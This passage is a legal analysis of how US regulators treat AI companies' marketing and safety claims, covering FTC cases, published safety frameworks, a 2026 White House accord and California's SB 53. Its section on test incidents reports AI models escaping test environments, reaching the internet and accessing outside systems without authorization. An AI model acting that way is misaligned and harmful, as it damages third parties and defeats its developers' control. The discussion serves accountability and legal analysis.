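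The FTC made the settlement final in January 2025, and its announcement describes no payment. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the agency's chairman, supported the case. His *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) on IntelliVision explains his vote on the bias claim without deciding whether an unbiased system must have equal error rates across groups. He wrote that people disagree about what bias means. Because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, he reasoned, the company needed evidence for every reasonable meaning consumers might give it, including equal error rates.

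Ferguson's reasoning also applies to "safe". One parent may take the word to mean that a chatbot won't encourage self-harm, and another that it won't have sexual conversations with a child. A developer that doesn't specify which risks it means may need evidence about both. Ferguson's statement isn't binding, since he wrote only for himself, but it follows the FTC's older rule that a seller is liable if any reasonable reading of its claim is false.

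### Weapons scanners in schools

The case closest to an AI safety claim is against Evolv, which sells walk-through scanners used in schools, stadiums and hospitals. Evolv advertised that AI let its scanners detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that schools made up half of Evolv's business and that more than 800 schools had its scanners.

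In October 2022, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that an Evolv scanner had reportedly missed. School officials then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. In 2023, Evolv added a more sensitive setting for knives but acknowledged that it would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and possibly require more staff. The company had advertised the benefits of high and low sensitivity together.

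AI developers face a similar trade-off. Stricter chatbot filters block more of the dangerous requests, but usually more of the harmless ones too. A developer that advertised a refusal rate measured with strict filters, then loosened them after users complained, would be claiming a level of safety that its customers no longer had.

The FTC's second count was about outside testing. Evolv had cited a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". But according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report. Evolv had also sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences.

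NBC Chicago reported that Evolv had released a 25-page version of the center's results but withheld a 52-page version. According to the longer version, the scanners caught most guns but only 58% of knives. A developer that describes its chatbot as "tested by outside experts" could have the same problem if it chose the tests or edited the experts' conclusions. Parents would reasonably assume that the experts had been free to publish bad results.

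The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) did not require Evolv to pay anything, but it bars the company from making claims about weapons detection, false alarms or testing without competent and reliable evidence. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The order excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them, presumably because those schools had a better chance to see how the product worked.

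The commissioners voted 5–0 to bring the case but disagreed about the cancellations. The FTC had sued under Section 13(b), which hasn't let the agency recover money since AMG. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) dissented from the cancellation part of the order because she thought it exceeded the agency's power. Commissioner Ferguson considered it close to the limit but lawful, because it only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments and didn't require refunds of past ones.

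Evolv (2025) later announced that 92% of the eligible customers had kept their contracts, and estimated that the cancellations would cost it about $445,000 in annual recurring revenue. A school might keep scanners it would never have chosen without the company's claims, because replacing them mid-contract is a nuisance. So Evolv couldn't use these figures alone to show that its claims hadn't mattered much to schools.

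Evolv also said that the FTC hadn't challenged the "core efficacy" of its products, only how its past marketing described them. That is a fair description of a deception case, but it doesn't rebut the FTC's allegations, because the scanners could be useful and still fall well short of detecting every weapon.

### Promises of income and other business claims

The largest sums come from cases about income claims. Air AI sold AI-related business opportunities to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC alleged that the company misled buyers about their likely earnings and their chances of a refund, and that it lacked support for its claims about its products' performance. The proposed settlement would ban Air AI from selling business opportunities and impose an $18 million judgment, as DiResta reports.

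A judgment can be much larger than what a company pays. FBA Machine promised customers substantial income from online stores run with AI-powered software and, according to the FTC, defrauded them of more than $15 million. The settlement set a judgment of $15.7 million but suspended part of it because the company and its owner could not afford the full amount.

Growth Cave sold software that it said would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. The FTC said customers still had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and write the messages to potential buyers. The settlement, announced in January 2026, bars the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to increase revenue or efficiency. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the clause appears to cover both products that contain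 no AI and products whose AI doesn't deliver the promised results.

Losses are easier to count when people have paid for a promised income. The FTC also has rules on business opportunities and telemarketing, and a company that breaks one can owe redress that the agency couldn't get in court for an ordinary Section 5 violation. No comparable rule covers claims that a chatbot is safe.

Cox Media Group and two smaller firms told advertisers that an AI service called "Active Listening" could target local ads using conversations picked up by consumers' smart devices, and that the consumers had agreed to it. In a 2026 case, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring the firms to pay $930,000 in total, including $880,000 from Cox.

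### The pattern in the settlements

| Company | Main claim | Evidence behind the claim | Enforcer's theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces (Texas, 2024) | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | Internal metrics | Rate "likely inaccurate" | Must define metrics or use an auditor; no payment |
| Evolv (2024) | Detects all weapons, ignores harmless items | Report that the company allegedly helped shape | False or unsubstantiated; testing not independent | Limits on claims; some schools could cancel; no payment |
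| DoNotPay (2025) | Works like a human lawyer | No tests of most legal features | False or unsubstantiated | Limits on claims; $193,000 |
| IntelliVision (2025) | "Zero gender or racial bias" | No adequate tests; NIST results pointed the other way | False or unsubstantiated | Limits on claims; no payment announced |
| Workado (2025) | 98.3% accurate | Tests on academic text only | False or unsubstantiated | Limits on claims; no payment |
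| FBA Machine (2025) | Substantial income from AI-run stores | Promised earnings didn't appear | False earnings claims | Sales ban; $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Growth Cave (2026) | Automates "nearly 100%" of running a course | Users did much of the work by hand | False capability claim, among others | Limits on AI claims, among other terms |
| Air AI (2026) | High earnings and refund guarantees | Inadequate support for earnings and performance | False or unsubstantiated | Sales ban; $18 million judgment |
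| Cox Media Group and two others (2026) | AI targets ads using overheard conversations | Service used no voice data | False capability and consent claims | Limits on claims; $930,000 |

Companies that make specific claims do badly in these cases. An investigator can compare "98.3%" with a test result, or "nearly 100%" automation with the steps customers had to do by hand. The phrase "robot lawyer" sounds vaguer, but DoNotPay had explained what its robot lawyer would do, so the FTC could check whether anyone had tested it.

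The enforcers may also have chosen these cases because the evidence was easy to find. Workado's 98.3% figure came from students who had also published the less favorable results, and NIST had posted IntelliVision's test results. In Evolv's case, a student had been stabbed and the longer test report had leaked. But developers of general-purpose chatbots hold much of the relevant evidence, including tests of unreleased versions and records of dangerous conversations. The FTC would probably need a civil investigative demand to get it.

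The settlements are much weaker evidence of what a court would decide. No judge ruled on whether consumers understood "zero bias" to mean equal error rates, or whether Pieces had checked enough summaries. Most of the companies were small, and a small company may settle a case it could win because a trial would cost more than the settlement. Evolv and Cox are bigger, but they have far fewer resources than a leading AI developer. OpenAI could afford to litigate for years, commission consumer surveys and appeal an unfavorable reading of its advertisements.

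Most of the cases also concern what a product could do or how much money it would make. Evolv's claims were about physical safety, and Pieces's error rate mattered to patients' safety, but none of these companies had promised that a general-purpose chatbot was safe for the people talking to it. Such a promise covers many more situations than a claim about a text detector's accuracy. The FTC could still ask a chatbot developer, as it asked Workado, whether its tests resembled actual use of the product.

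### From Operation AI Comply to 2026

The FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a sweep of five cases, in September 2024, when Lina Khan was chair. It targeted DoNotPay, the AI writing service Rytr, and three sellers of online business opportunities (Ascend Ecom, Empire Holdings Group and FBA Machine). The cases against Evolv and IntelliVision followed within three months.

The FTC continued to bring deception cases after Ferguson became chairman in 2025. According to DLA Piper, by February 2026 it had filed three new ones over AI marketing, against Workado, Air AI and Growth Cave. Income claims remained a large part of the work. The Growth Cave settlement used nearly the same language about AI and profits as the 2025 orders that closed the three business opportunity cases from 2024.

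The evidence standard also stayed the same. The Evolv and DoNotPay orders, drafted under Khan, require competent and reliable evidence, and so does the Workado order, finalized under Ferguson. This isn't surprising, since Ferguson had voted for the Evolv and IntelliVision cases while in the minority.

The FTC abandoned the theory behind the Rytr case, that a company could be liable for supplying a tool that others might use to deceive. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation", and the Commission set aside the Rytr order that December. DiResta describes the result as a "dual approach", with less enforcement against AI technology itself and continued enforcement against false claims about it.

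DiResta wrote in August 2026, two months before the FTC demanded records on security incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those demands suggest that the agency now looks beyond advertising. But even if it looked only at advertising, a developer that advertised a false error rate, as Texas accused Pieces of doing, would have a problem, because the FTC's July 2026 proposal on accuracy treats such a claim as possible deception.

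## Published safety commitments as enforceable promises

Enforcers can check whether a company kept its promises about its own conduct, just as they checked product claims in the marketing cases. The FTC developed this broken-promise theory in cases about privacy policies. Suppose a developer publishes a policy of testing every new model for dangerous abilities before release, and then releases one untested. The company has misled people who believed the policy, even if the model never hurts anyone.

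In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of breaking a promise not to release members' optional details, such as income and occupation, without permission. The FTC alleged that outside companies got the details anyway and used them for advertising. Few American websites had to publish a privacy policy by law at the time, so GeoCities could have chosen not to make the promise. The FTC later applied the same reasoning to security promises, including Microsoft's claims about its Passport sign-in service.

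AI developers began publishing safety frameworks and system cards in much the same way, before any American law required them to.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework consists largely of conditional promises. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels and commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" level. To show that OpenAI broke this promise, an investigator would have to prove that a model reached the level and that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the level. If it decides that a model falls just short, an investigator would need its internal test results to determine whether it had good grounds.

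The wording can also be unclear. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI treated the coding model as High for cybersecurity, but said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It also said the wording was ambiguous. The FTC can hold a company to any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous claim, but few consumers have formed any interpretation of a clause like this one.

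System cards are easier to check because they mostly report tests that the company has already run. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 described testing by a team that later became METR, the nonprofit now involved in the FTC's investigation. OpenAI disclosed that the team hadn't had access to the final version of the model. If the company had advertised GPT-4 as "independently tested" without disclosing this, the system card would have been good evidence that the advertisement was a half-truth.

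### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. Developers should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and ensure that they don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee both.

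Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

A voluntary promise can come under Section 5. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges about tracking people who used Apple's Safari browser. One charge was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry group's self-regulatory code. Google had to pay because it was already under an FTC order, but the reasoning about the code would also apply to a company that wasn't under an order.

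The accord's vagueness is a bigger obstacle. It calls for "robust internal controls" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and reasonable people could disagree about whether a company's controls were robust. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was violating it. The court regarded the code as aspirational. That was a securities case, but an AI developer would probably make the same argument about the accord.

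The companies made more definite commitments in December. By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. An investigator could easily check whether a company had hired an auditor by the deadline. The promise about the board meeting is much harder to break, because a company can aim to hold a meeting without ever holding one. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

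The White House published these commitments, so the FTC would have a stronger case if a company had repeated them in its own announcements, and a stronger one still if a company had falsely announced that it had met them.

The accord also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't specify who may conduct an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but her criticism is correct. A developer could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them and argue that it had kept its promise. If the developer then told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could bring an ordinary deception case, as it did over Evolv's "fully independent" testing.

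### Objections to the theory

Hardly anyone reads a safety framework before using a chatbot, but hardly anyone reads privacy policies either. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimates that an American would need roughly 200 hours a year to read the policies of all the websites they visited. The FTC still brought cases over privacy policies because it doesn't have to show that anyone relied on them. Private plaintiffs can have more trouble if they haven't read the policy. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed claims by Northwest Airlines passengers whose records the airline had given to the government, noting that they hadn't claimed to have read its privacy policy.

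The comparison with privacy is weaker on materiality. A privacy policy concerns the customer's own data, while a promise to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon protects everybody. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet might choose the same chatbot even if the developer had made no such promise. A developer could try to rebut the presumption that safety claims are material with a survey showing that the promise doesn't affect customers' choices.

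The FTC would have two good answers to such a survey. First, it can judge a statement by how its intended audience would understand it, and business customers have practical reasons to read a system card before they connect a model to their files and accounts. Second, developers repeat their safety commitments to the general public. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the accord, Altman said on CNBC that OpenAI had to be able to "make very confident safety cases and claims" so that people would be less anxious. He seems to expect safety claims to affect what the public thinks of OpenAI's products.

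A developer could also argue that a promise about future conduct isn't a claim of fact. If it sincerely planned to test every model and later changed its mind, its original statement of intent was true. The argument fails if the company never meant to keep the promise. Courts have long treated present intention as a fact, so an email in which executives agreed to ignore their safety framework whenever a rival got ahead could prove that the framework was misleading when they published it. The argument is also weak for present-tense statements such as "we test every frontier model before release," because they describe what the company does now.

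The FTC has gone further and treated a broken promise as deception without alleging that the company was insincere when it made the promise. Toysmart, an online toy store, told customers that it would never share their information. When the business failed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list, and the FTC sued. Toysmart settled, as most companies in privacy cases have, so the case is weak evidence of whether a court would accept the theory.

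A stronger precedent comes from unfairness law. In Orkin Exterminating Company v. FTC (1988), a federal appeals court upheld an FTC ruling against a pest control company that had raised the annual fees on more than 200,000 contracts after promising not to. The FTC didn't have to show that Orkin had planned the increase from the start. But Orkin's customers had contracts and could calculate their losses, whereas chatbot users have no comparable contract about how the developer will test its next model.

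Developers reserve the right to change their frameworks and have done so. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Since April 2025 OpenAI's framework has let the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A company doesn't break its promise by changing a policy if it announces the change before acting on it. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, acted first. It promised not to rent out customers' information, began renting it out, and only then revised its policy. The FTC alleged in 2004 that the early rentals made the promise false and that applying the new policy to data it had already collected was unfair. OpenAI's exception for a rival's release also has conditions, including that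 OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change, so it couldn't rely on the exception if it relaxed its safeguards in secret.

However, Gateway's customers had already handed over their data when the terms changed, while a chatbot user who dislikes a weaker safety policy can usually cancel. The right to amend is therefore a better defense for a safety framework than for a privacy policy, provided the company uses it openly.

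The most serious objection to the theory is that liability might make companies publish less, as it might with other safety claims. The best reply is that deception law punishes false statements, so a developer that accurately reports a bad test result faces little risk under this theory. A confident promise carries more risk, but the public loses little if companies stop making promises they don't intend to keep.

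Privacy law suggests the reply is only partly right. Websites kept publishing privacy policies, but California has required many of them to do so since 2004. A company can also meet such a requirement with a long policy that reserves the right to do almost anything. A developer worried about liability could likewise keep its framework and replace "we will" with "we may".

### What the FTC has demanded since 2023

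In 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand. According to the law firm FKKS, the agency asked for all advertisements and public statements about the abilities and accuracy of OpenAI's products, all disclosures about their risks, and any research into what consumers understood. It also asked for the company's policies for assessing risk before releasing a new model.

In one request, the FTC asked OpenAI how many complaints it had received about specific instances of the harms listed as "safety challenges" in the GPT-4 system card. A developer that has described a risk in its own report can hardly claim in court that the risk was unforeseen. This helps investigators, but it also gives developers a reason to describe fewer risks. More than three years later, the FTC has not publicly charged OpenAI over the matters in that demand.

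In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to order seven companies to answer questions for its study of companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked what the companies told users and parents about intended audiences and possible harms, and how they enforced their own rules and age restrictions. If a company's terms bar young children but it makes no effort to keep them out, its answers could reveal a broken promise. But this was a general study, so the FTC would normally open a separate investigation before bringing charges.

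The current investigation began in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold report that the FTC opened it before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, so that incident can't have been the original reason. The agency confirmed the investigation on September 30, a day after the companies signed the accord. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) calls it the first major US regulatory action since reports of such incidents emerged.

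Two weeks later, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. An agency spokesperson confirmed that the FTC was looking for potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it has announced no charges since.

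The FTC hasn't publicly explained METR's role. The nonprofit tests models for developers and doesn't sell a chatbot to consumers, so it would be an odd target for a deception case, but it could be a valuable witness. The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may have relevant evidence, and Curi's source said demands to outside AI organizations would follow. METR's records might show which version of a model it tested, how much time and access it had, and whether the developer summarized its findings fairly. But if evaluators feared that every test would bring a subpoena, some might become less willing to work with developers.

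FTC Chairman Ferguson, whose agency could enforce these promises, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the companies, and he attended the meeting, according to Stan. He therefore knows what the companies agreed to do, but he might hesitate to sue over voluntary commitments that the administration presents as a success.

### When models under test entered real systems

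In 2026 several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI reported incidents of their own, as Mascellino recounts. One of OpenAI's incidents involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These incidents bear on whether the developers can control their models, but it is harder to say which of the developers' public statements became false as a result.

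According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, testers told the models they were in a simulation when a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The testers' statement was false, but they made it to Claude, and Section 5 protects only consumers.

A general claim that ChatGPT or Claude is safe to use would be a poor basis for a case. Many of the incidents involved models that weren't yet available to the public, and the organizations whose systems they entered were harmed whether or not they had read anything the developer published. A statistic in a system card might not support a case either. If a developer had reported that a model exceeded its permissions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test runs, four break-ins in 20,000 runs would be a rate of 1 in 5,000, well within the claim.

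A statement about containment would be far easier to challenge. If a developer had publicly said it ran its hacking tests in isolated environments without internet access, a single misconfigured test could make the statement false, even if the developer had believed it. The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to consumers. This would probably be easiest with businesses that let the developer's models operate their software, because those businesses need to know whether the developer can keep a model within its limits.

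Promises about procedure may also be enforceable. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face incident. Company emails reportedly showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate or enhanced security checks. The emails alone don't prove deception, but if OpenAI had publicly promised such checks at the time, the emails could show that it broke the promise and that its executives knew.

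Investigators should also examine what the companies said after the incidents. A developer that reports one break-in and tells the public it has found no others is making a new safety claim, and needs a thorough search of its records to support it. Investigators can also compare what a company tells customers with what it tells investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models' autonomous capabilities "could increase the potential for harm", as Duball reports. If a company gives investors that kind of warning while telling customers that its agents are fully under control, the FTC can ask why the two accounts differ.

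A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident relies on a California law against unauthorized computer access. That law suits a break-in better than a deception claim would, because the plaintiffs don't have to show that OpenAI made a false statement.

Incidents that happened before the companies signed the accord can't make it false. But the signatories have now said that developers should ensure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. If one of them announces that it has met this standard and its model then breaks into another company, the FTC will have a much clearer statement on which to base a case.

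### California's rule on false safety statements

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses such statements more directly. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the most powerful systems. These developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it.

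| | Section 5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any misleading claim that matters to consumers | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with a framework |
| Misled consumers | FTC must show that reasonable consumers were likely to be misled | No separate consumer test |
| Honest mistakes | No defense | Exempt if made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances |
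| Duty to publish a framework | None | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Penalty for a first violation | Usually an order to stop | Up to $1 million |
| Enforcer | FTC | California attorney general |

Under SB 53, it does not matter whether ordinary people read safety frameworks. The law also makes it harder for large developers to avoid liability by publishing nothing. They can still amend their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

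The law is much narrower than Section 5 in other ways. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law would almost certainly not cover the claim "safe for teens by default." It might cover a claim about keeping hacking tests isolated, because a developer can make a false statement about managing a catastrophic risk even if no catastrophe follows.

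SB 53's good-faith exemption could decide such a case. A developer that carefully checked its test environment but missed an obscure fault might escape liability under SB 53 but not under Section 5. A developer whose engineers had warned that the environment was connected to the internet would struggle to argue that its statement was reasonable.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated SB 53, but private groups can't sue under the law and have to persuade the attorney general to act. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in the Hugging Face case also cite SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI can't escape responsibility on the grounds that its model acted autonomously.

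SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer choose most of the thresholds and safeguards. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less in the next version, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

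## How the substantial injury test applies to model outputs

A developer can avoid many deception claims by promising less, but it can still face an unfairness claim. Suppose a company says nothing about its chatbot's safety, and the chatbot tells a few users each year that a fatal combination of medicines is harmless. To call this unfair, the FTC would first have to show substantial injury, meaning that the chatbot's answers cause or are likely to cause consumers real harm that is large enough to count. If it could, it would then consider whether users could have avoided the harm and whether benefits outweigh it.

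This three-part test dates from 1980. Since the 1960s the FTC had considered whether a practice injured consumers, violated public policy or was unethical. In the 1970s it began using unfairness to attack what it saw as violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress, according to a 2003 FTC speech. When two senators asked about the limits of this power, the FTC replied with a letter, now known as the Unfairness Statement, that made consumer injury the main test and ruled out unethical conduct as a separate ground.

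Congress wrote the injury test into the FTC Act in 1994, as 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC can still cite public policy as evidence, but not as its main reason for calling a practice unfair. To call a chatbot's reply unfair, the FTC would have to show that it substantially injured consumers or was likely to, not just that it was callous or offensive.

### Money, safety and emotional harm

Most substantial injuries involve money, but the FTC also counts "unwarranted health and safety risks". Its example is a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, which had given away sample razor blades in a way that could have let small children get them. A chatbot that discusses drug doses with adults might raise a similar problem if its maker does little to keep children off the service.

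An injury can also be substantial because it affects many people, even if each loses very little. Suppose a chatbot misstates a tax rule and 500,000 users each lose $20. Few would bother to sue, but together they have lost $10 million. The FTC doesn't always have to wait until people lose money, because a "significant risk of concrete harm" can also count as substantial injury.

The agency said it would not pursue trivial or speculative harms. It also would not ordinarily treat emotional impact as a substantial injury, so it wouldn't ban an advertisement for offending viewers' tastes or beliefs. But it said emotional effects might count in an extreme case with clearly demonstrated tangible injury, and compared this with the federal ban on debt collectors' harassing late-night calls. The exception matters for chatbots because many of the reported harms begin with a user's state of mind.

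### A rare hazard in 1.3 million tractors

The closest precedent for a rare dangerous output is the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), a case about gasoline tractors. The company had made about 1.3 million of them since 1939, with the fuel tank in front of the driver, above and behind the engine. Heat could build up pressure in the tank, and if the driver then loosened the fuel cap, gasoline could shoot up to 20 feet into the air and catch fire.

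Harvester knew about the problem by 1955 and received its first report of an injury in 1957. Over more than 40 years, 12 tractors, or about one in every 108,000, had accidents known to have caused injuries. The accidents killed at least one person and burned eleven others, some of whom were severely disfigured.

The company's early warnings were poor. In 1958 it sent dealers a bulletin, which they generally didn't pass on to farmers. From 1963 its manuals for new tractors told drivers not to open the cap when the engine was hot, but didn't mention the danger of a fuel geyser. In 1980 Harvester finally wrote to about 630,000 customers to explain the danger and offer them a free replacement cap. The campaign cost about $2.8 million.

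An administrative law judge ruled that Harvester's silence had been both deceptive and unfair. The Commission disagreed that it was deceptive, reasoning that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe, not that it is free of every hazard. The tractors had an accident rate below 0.001%, so they were still fit for normal use.

But the Commission held that the silence was unfair. A death and several severe burns were a substantial injury, even though few people were hurt. The agency had acted over fewer injuries before, including in a toy case with evidence of only three eye injuries. The silence also met the other two parts of the test, since farmers didn't understand the danger and a warning cost little compared with the injuries it could prevent. The Commission issued no order, because Harvester had already warned its customers and the industry had moved to diesel.

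In the Harvester decision, a low accident rate helped the company against the deception charge but not the unfairness charge. A general chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in a million conversations is in much the same position. It is still fit for homework and email, so the FTC would struggle to argue that selling it without a warning was deceptive. Under Harvester, though, the lack of a warning could be unfair if the developer knew that such answers had killed or badly injured people.

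The precedent has limits. Harvester's offense was failing to warn people, and the complaint didn't allege that the tractors were defective. The decision therefore supports a duty to tell users about a known danger more than a duty to retrain or withdraw a model. Harvester's engineers could also reproduce the problem and describe it in a sentence. A developer may know only that its model is more likely to give dangerous advice late in a long conversation, which makes for a less useful warning.

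The Commission was also wary of requiring too many warnings. It noted that people can get hurt on a tractor in dozens of ways, and that an advertisement disclosing all of them would be useless. A chatbot can go wrong in far more ways than a tractor, so a developer would need to warn users about the serious dangers it knows of, but not about every possible bad answer.

### When nobody has been hurt yet

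Twelve people had already been hurt when the FTC ruled against Harvester. The agency had much more difficulty with its case against D-Link, which sold routers and internet-connected cameras. It alleged that the devices had basic security flaws, such as login details built into the software, and that attackers could exploit these flaws with simple, widely available tools.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems, Inc.* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the FTC's unfairness claim. The FTC had said that the security flaws dated from 2011 and that it had investigated thoroughly, but it hadn't identified anyone whose data had been stolen or whose camera had been hacked. The judge concluded that the allegations showed "a mere possibility of injury at best". He contrasted them with the FTC's case against the hotel company Wyndham, in which the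 agency had alleged the theft of data belonging to hundreds of thousands of customers and more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges.

A developer could use the D-Link ruling against a complaint based only on safety tests. Suppose researchers show that a chatbot will explain how to mix a poisonous gas if they disguise the request as fiction. They have found a flaw without identifying anyone it has harmed. The developer's argument gets stronger the longer the chatbot has been on sale without a known injury.

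But the ruling doesn't require the FTC to wait until someone is harmed. The judge dismissed the claim because the complaint lacked facts showing that harm was likely, and he let the agency try again. Hogan Lovells' *Court trims FTC complaint asserting deception and unfairness claims* points out that he also suggested tying the unfairness claim to D-Link's security promises. A consumer's purchase of an insecure device would then "likely be in the ballpark" of substantial injury. D-Link later settled the allegations about its promises and agreed to set up a software security program, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Corporation and D-Link Systems, Inc*.

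Under that approach, a parent who pays $20 a month for a chatbot advertised as safe for teenagers has lost money if the chatbot isn't safe, even if her child is unharmed. The argument is weaker for the many people who use a chatbot for free.

Two rulings in the FTC's case against Kochava, which sold location data from mobile phones, show what the agency has to add when it relies on a risk of injury. Kochava's data recorded each phone's location about every 15 minutes. The FTC argued that buyers could use the data to follow people to places such as abortion clinics, exposing them to discrimination or violence.

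In *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava Inc* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho accepted that a company can substantially injure people by exposing them to a significant risk of harm from others. But it dismissed the complaint because the FTC hadn't said how probable the harm was. The judge listed more than a dozen places where the agency had written that something "could" or "may" happen, or was "possible".

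The FTC amended its complaint with real examples of people harmed after companies disclosed their location or app data. Kochava objected that none of the examples involved its own data. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc* (2024), the same judge said that this objection "misses the point", because harm from the sale of similar data supported the claim that Kochava's sales were likely to cause harm.

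If this reasoning holds, the FTC could cite injuries linked to one company's chatbot in a case against another company, but it would need to show that the two chatbots are similar in ways relevant to those injuries. Showing similarity was fairly easy with location data, because a phone's coordinates reveal the same clinic visit whoever sells them. Chatbots can give opposite answers to the same suicidal teenager, so the FTC would also want transcripts showing that the second chatbot gives the same kind of dangerous reply.

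The Kochava rulings aren't strong authority, though. In the 2024 decision, the judge had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true and ruled only that they made a plausible claim, although Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, written by three former federal officials, treats the decision as a finding that the data sales caused substantial injury. Kochava filed a proposed settlement with the FTC in May 2026 that would ban it from selling data about sensitive locations without people's consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). The agency finalized the settlement without having to prove how likely the harm was.

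### From a tiny rate to many injuries

To estimate how many people a chatbot seriously injures in a year, the FTC would need to know how many vulnerable people use the chatbot, how often they get dangerous replies, and how often those replies lead to serious injuries.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that this was about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users.

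Suppose that each week 1 in 1,000 of those people gets a dangerous reply, and that 1 in 1,000 dangerous replies leads to a serious injury that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Both rates are invented. At those rates, ChatGPT would give 1,200 dangerous replies a week, or 62,400 a year, and cause about 62 serious injuries a year.

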